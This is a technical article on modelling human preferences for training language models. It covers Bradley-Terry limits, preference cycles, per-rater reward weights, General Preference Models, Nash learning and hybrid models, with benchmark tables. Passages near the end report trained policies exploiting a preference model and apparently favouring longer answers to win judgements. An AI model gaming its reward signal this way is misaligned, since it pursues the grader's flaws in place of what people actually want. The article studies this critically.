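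| Weights of the responses | Average agreement between two raters | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 16, 4, 1 | 75% | 0.3% |

Real raters vary less than random rankings imply. The agreement rates of about 63% and 73% cited earlier are close to the last two rows. Experts in other fields can agree more closely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each expert's ranking from pairwise comparisons had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.92 with the group's consensus. Even when average agreement is high, raters can still split into camps on a few prompts.

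A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns a panel of fixed size. Under the weighted model, the share of all possible raters who prefer response i to response j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is Zermelo's formula, so Bradley-Terry fits the whole population's preferences exactly, and those preferences contain no cycles. Cycles arise in a panel because a few raters can, by chance, produce majorities that the population doesn't share, mostly between responses of similar weight. A reward model would be better if it did not reproduce those chance majorities.

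Cycles that persist however many raters are added require groups with different rankings, as in Condorcet's example. In one calculation that allows for such groups, Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. But nobody knows whether real populations resemble random draws. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should model pairwise preferences directly and train policies as players in a game. Their proof that scores cannot represent a cycle supports this advice better than their probability estimates do.

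### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A developer needs more than pooled votes to find out whether a population contains groups that disagree. If half of the raters rank three responses ABC and the other half rank them CBA, the votes on every pair split evenly. The same happens if half rank them ACB and half BCA. B is everyone's second choice in the first population, and C is in the second. A developer looking for a compromise would want to know which response is everyone's second choice, but can't tell from the pooled pairwise votes.

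*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who cast each vote, no estimator from a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover how much the gap between two responses varies from rater to rater, even from unlimited data.

The same problem arises with a single pair. Suppose 68% of anonymous votes favour A. The table gives three explanations that fit equally well.

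| Raters who truly prefer A | Error rate | Votes for A | Raters who change their answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 68% | 44% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| 68% | 0% | 68% | 0% |

Asking the same raters again helps separate the explanations, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated their error rates this way. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats these repeats as a separate source of data and adds the possibility that some raters have no preference but had to pick. It shows that no estimator can determine which explanation is right from anonymous yes-or-no votes alone. Repeats don't fully separate the explanations either, because careless and indifferent raters both change their answers, so letting raters declare a tie also helps.

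If each rater ranks all three responses, the developer can see whether B or C is the usual second choice. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that rankings of at least three responses are necessary to identify types of rater. Pairwise votes also reveal each rater's ranking if the developer records who cast them and each person judges all three pairs. Many developers split rankings into anonymous pairs before training, which loses this information.

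### Separate scores for each rater

Tournesol already fits separate scores for each contributor, but only for videos that the contributor has compared. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) do something similar with a language model, so that the scores extend to new responses. The network computes a list of features φ for each response, and rater h has a personal list of weights w(h). The score is the weighted sum

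s(h, y) = w(h) · φ(y).

Training fits the features and each rater's weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the data must record which rater made each choice. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights from a few of their comparisons. The model still can't represent a cycle in one rater's preferences, but it can represent cycles in the majority preferences across raters.

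Scores can again grow without limit in this last step, because with 30 comparisons and 32 features, some set of weights will almost always rank every comparison correctly. If a developer then averages scores across users, the users with the largest weights dominate the average.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on about 61,000 comparisons with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same 10 comparisons did not improve its predictions, which suggests that training on pooled votes had not produced features that distinguish raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did no better than chance when given the 10 comparisons in a prompt.

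A more realistic test used 8 or 10 existing reward models as raters. The method learned to predict one model's preferences from the other models' comparisons and 50 of that model's own, and it matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. Because the existing models largely agreed with one another, the team kept only comparisons on which at least three of them opposed the majority. The results therefore show what personal weights can add where disagreement is common, but not how much they would add on ordinary data. Neither test used individual people as raters.

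The possible benefit of knowing the user depends on why raters disagree. Suppose 51% of votes favour one response. If 51% of raters always prefer that response and the rest always prefer the other, a system that knows the user can satisfy everyone instead of 51%. But knowing the user doesn't help if every rater picks that response 51% of the time.

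## Preference models that can represent cycles

Even with separate weights for each rater, a reward model can't represent a cycle in one person's preferences, because it still gives each response a single score for that person. A preference model instead takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the log-odds that raters choose one over the other. It can represent cycles because these log-odds don't have to sum to zero around a cycle.

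The most direct version is a language model that takes both responses as input, like the judges in *GRAM*. It can learn any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 runs. Its output can also depend on which response comes first.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the General Preference Model (GPM), which avoids both problems. The network processes each response once and outputs a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single score. A simple formula then combines any two vectors into the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, so the network needs to run only 64 times to compare 64 responses.

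### From two vectors to log-odds

In the smallest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂). The log-odds of choosing A over B are

ℓ(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The product is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B reverses its sign, so the model favours the same response in either order. The product equals the length of vector A times the length of vector B times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so the model favours A when that angle is between zero and half a turn.

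For rock-paper-scissors, place three arrows of length 1 a third of a turn apart:

| Option | Vector |
|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Paper | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The log-odds of rock over scissors are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.87 for scissors over paper and for paper over rock, so each option beats the next 70% of the time, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.6. Log-odds grow with the square of the arrows' length, so making all three arrows 59% longer raises the win rate to 90%.

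Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every response has a vector of the form (s, 1), so the product is s(A) − s(B). These vectors all point into the upper half of the plane, so they can't represent a cycle, which requires vectors that surround the origin.

If the arrows can have any length, two numbers per response are enough to reproduce any log-odds among three responses. In the earlier example, where the log-odds were ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, Bradley-Terry put B first. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (5, ε) for B and (0, ε) for C reproduce all three log-odds. Larger sets of responses may need more planes. Each response then has a pair of numbers for each plane, and the model adds up the products from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response can reproduce any log-odds among 2k responses.

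The network scales each vector to length 1, and a separate component sets a weight for each plane based on the prompt. Training minimises the usual loss, −ln σ(ℓ), where ℓ is the weighted sum of products divided by 0.1.

### Artificial cycles and standard benchmarks

The team tested the model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, which has ratings of each response on several qualities. They picked three responses to a prompt and judged each pair by a different quality, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another, so that the winners formed a cycle. Four such data sets had between 216 and 363 examples each. After 50 epochs, a GPM based on Gemma 2B predicted 100% of the preferences in all four, while a Bradley-Terry model of the same size predicted 50% in one and about 62% in the others.

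No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry result of 62% is close to the ceiling of 67%, although the paper describes it as random guessing. The accuracy figures come from the training data set, though the paper says the comparison pairs were different. They are good evidence that the network can store cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

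Among models trained on about 80,000 Skywork comparisons, the gain on RewardBench was large for Gemma 2B and small for Llama 3.1 8B. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained both kinds of model again on Skywork data in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

| Base model | Experiment | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | GPM, 4 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
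| Gemma 2B | Repeated | 79.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

With two numbers per response, the gain for Gemma fell from 5.5 points in the original paper to 1.2 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, mostly because their Bradley-Terry baseline was much stronger. One possible reason is that they divided every model's outputs by 0.1 in the loss, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss printed in the original paper has no such factor. The size of the scores at the start of training may therefore explain part of the original gain.

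### A policy that no other policy beats

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best response for a policy to learn. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the search for a best response with a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers its answer. Write P(π over π′) for this probability, averaged over prompts and answers. The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

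π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

The game has the same rules for both players, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes each option a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins 30% of the time with B, and wins 70% of the time with C, which averages to 50% if a tie counts as half a win. A policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C.

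The solution is less obvious when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. At equilibrium, each option's probability is proportional to how far the other two options' win rates against each other are from 50%, so A gets 29%, B 14% and C 57%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry ranks A first. But most of A's wins are against B, which the equilibrium policy chooses only 14% of the time.

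Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium also reflects a divided population better. In a version of their example, three groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, and each cares about only one of the three pairs. The equilibrium policy produces the options 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, while a policy that maximises only the Bradley-Terry score always produces the same one. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, that policy would switch entirely to another option. The usual divergence penalty weakens this contrast. With β = 1, the largest score gap in this example, about 0.07, multiplies the odds by only 1.07, so the Bradley-Terry policy would barely move from the starting model.

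Training a policy against a copy of itself may not reach the equilibrium. When the policy favours A, C becomes the best reply, then B, then A again. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, reduces this cycling by using a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. The equilibrium is unique when there is a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model. If the algorithm stores every probability separately and updates it exactly, the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. The experiments used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, which gives a bound of 12.5, too large to guarantee much.

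In those experiments, the team trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, and the language model PaLM 2 Large compared their summaries. The best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model 60% of the time. The team also trained a policy only to beat the starting model, a fixed opponent like the one in IPO. It beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with the reward-model policy. The team suspects this policy had learned to exploit the preference model.

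Munos and colleagues caution that they did not intend their comparison with the reward model to show which approach is better, since the two approaches used different learned models. Their preference model was slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons, peaking at about 78% against the reward model's 76%. It took both summaries as input together, which could make details easier to compare even if the preferences contained no cycles. The best Nash-MD policy beat all 13 others in the paper, so cycles did not affect which policy ranked first.

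### Where average scores mislead without any cycle

Munos and colleagues also give an example in which Bradley-Terry holds exactly, but maximising the average score picks a policy that loses to another policy. Options A, B and C have scores of 0, ln 9 (about 2.20) and ln 2 (about 0.69). If the developer can choose any policy, always writing B is best by every measure. Suppose instead that the policy has to write A exactly twice as often as B.

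Writing A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average score of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always writing C. But C beats A two thirds of the time and B 2/11 of the time, so it beats the mixture with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99,

or 50.5%. In practice, a strong penalty for leaving a starting model that favours A two to one over B would have nearly the same effect as the restriction.

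A lead of half a percentage point is small, but score inflation can make the conflict worse. Suppose the policy has to write A four times as often as B, and B's score is 10. The mixture's average score is then 2.0, almost three times C's score, yet C beats the mixture 53% of the time. Raising B's score further raises the mixture's average score but hardly changes its chance of beating C.

### A score with a cyclic part added

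Huang and colleagues combine a Bradley-Terry score with GPM vectors, partly because vectors of two numbers can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. The vectors in the cycle must surround the origin, but the vectors of all the responses that a given response beats must lie within half a turn of its own vector, in the same direction. Four numbers are enough, because two can represent the cycle and the other two can separate the winner from the rest.

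The paper also claims that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with an overall winner. Its example repeats the same circle of responses in every plane. Putting that circle in only one plane, with longer vectors, gives the same log-odds and leaves the other planes available to represent the winner. The example therefore doesn't prove the claim, because it rules out only one choice of vectors for the cycle.

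Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model computes

ℓ(A,B) = c₁ × (r(A) − r(B)) + c₂ × (antisymmetric product of v(A) and v(B)),

where r is a score and v is a vector of length 1. In theory this is the same split as in the Arena analysis, with every pair counting equally, so the cyclic part should average zero for every response.

The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero, and in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Write m for this average and u for a response's deviation from it, and write × for the antisymmetric product. Then

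v(A) × v(B) = (u(A) × m − u(B) × m) + u(A) × u(B).

The bracket is an ordinary difference between two scores, and it accounts for about 43% of the product's average squared size if the deviations are equally spread in all directions. The paper acknowledges that its cyclic component may contain some of the transitive signal.

In tests on synthetic data, each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The hybrid model learned the overall winner faster than GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy.

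The next table gives results on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. "2 + 1" means two numbers for the cyclic part and one score.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 | GPM, 4 | Hybrid, 2 + 1 | Hybrid, 4 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 70.7 |

Overall, GPM alone was no better than Bradley-Terry, and the hybrid was slightly better than both. The paper emphasises the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers. But all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the Llama model's lead of about one percentage point over Bradley-Terry probably comes from a single question.

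Huang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy over three rounds. In each round the policy wrote five responses per prompt, and training favoured those with higher predicted win rates. In one version, the weights of the two components changed between rounds. The table gives win rates after the third round, and those on AlpacaEval are adjusted for length.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama |
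|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM | 40.3 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.0 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

The changing weights gave the best results in all four columns, but they mostly reduced the influence of the cyclic part. In the first round, the score had a weight of 2 and the cyclic part had a weight of 0, and by the third round the weights were 1.58 and 0.42. Reversing the schedule, so that training began with the cyclic part, lowered the AlpacaEval result with the Llama preference model from 41.9 to 38.7. A Bradley-Terry model with its scores multiplied by the same factors would be a useful control, since larger scores alone also change the predicted win rates.

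### Why better accuracy need not come from cycles

A model with a single score could answer all these benchmark questions correctly, because picking the better of two responses or the best of four doesn't require representing a cycle. Any advantage for GPM or the hybrid has to come from how the network learns. Its extra outputs, the weights it computes from the prompt or the fixed length of its vectors could affect this.

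These details affect accuracy about as much as the full GPM's gain over Bradley-Terry. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing vectors of any length lowered RewardBench accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the full GPM beat Bradley-Terry by 0.8 to 1.3 points. A fairer baseline would have the same extra outputs and prompt-dependent weights but combine them into one score.

Learning real cycles also takes more data. Four responses form six pairs, and Bradley-Terry determines all six log-odds from three score gaps. A general preference model has to learn three more values. Since most preference data contain no loops, any cyclic part the network predicts is a generalisation from other prompts. The small cyclic share in the Arena votes suggests that modelling cycles may not help much, although individual responses could behave differently from whole models.

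These models are most justified when a developer has many votes on the same few responses and the cyclic part of those votes clearly exceeds noise. Without such votes, a gain in benchmark accuracy is a reason to use the architecture, but it is not evidence that raters have cyclic preferences.

### Log-odds can still inflate

A preference model has no arbitrary offset, because it outputs the log-odds for a pair directly. The log-odds can still grow without limit, even on a cycle that would prevent this in a Bradley-Terry model. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock in every recorded comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit has score gaps of zero. GPM can match all three results, so its loss keeps falling as its embedding vectors get longer.

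Fixing the length of the vectors prevents this growth. If every plane has a weight of 1, the sum of products can't exceed 1, so dividing it by 0.1 gives log-odds of at most 10. Larger plane weights raise this limit. Zhang and colleagues assume bounded weights in a proof, but they describe the network as requiring only nonnegative weights.

Huang and colleagues also use vectors of length 1 and clip the hybrid model's scores to a fixed range. Clipping makes the offset matter again, because if all the scores for a prompt drift above the top of the range, clipping makes them equal. Removing clipping changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 by between −0.5 and +0.1 points, but the paper doesn't report how large the scores became.

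The effect of inflated log-odds on the policy also depends on the payoff used in training. In Nash learning the payoff is a probability, so inflated log-odds can only push it closer to 0 or 1. General Preference Optimization (GPO), the policy training method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, uses average log-odds instead. In the uneven cycle above, suppose A's win rate against B rises from 90% to 100%. With probabilities as payoffs, the equilibrium share of C rises from 57% to 62.5%. With log-odds as payoffs, C's share starts at 64%, reaches 89% when the log-odds of A over B reach 10, and approaches 100% as they grow further, even though a policy that always writes C loses to B 70% of the time.

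Bounded log-odds also don't stop a policy from exploiting a preference model's errors. The table compares policies after three rounds of training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each cell gives the Bradley-Terry result first, then the GPM result.

| Preference model size and policy method | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
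| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 / 45.6 | 40.0 / 36.1 | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 / 48.3 | 42.2 / 37.7 | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 / 41.6 | 42.6 / 39.5 | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 / 41.5 | 40.4 / 39.0 | 1,969 / 3,249 |

SPPO trains on win probabilities and GPO on log-odds. Under both methods, GPM policies won more often before adjusting for length but less often after. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may value thorough answers more, but a bias towards length would produce the same pattern. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on GPM, tries to suppress exploitation of such biases by monitoring the policy for drift during training and adjusting the weights of the planes and the divergence penalty.
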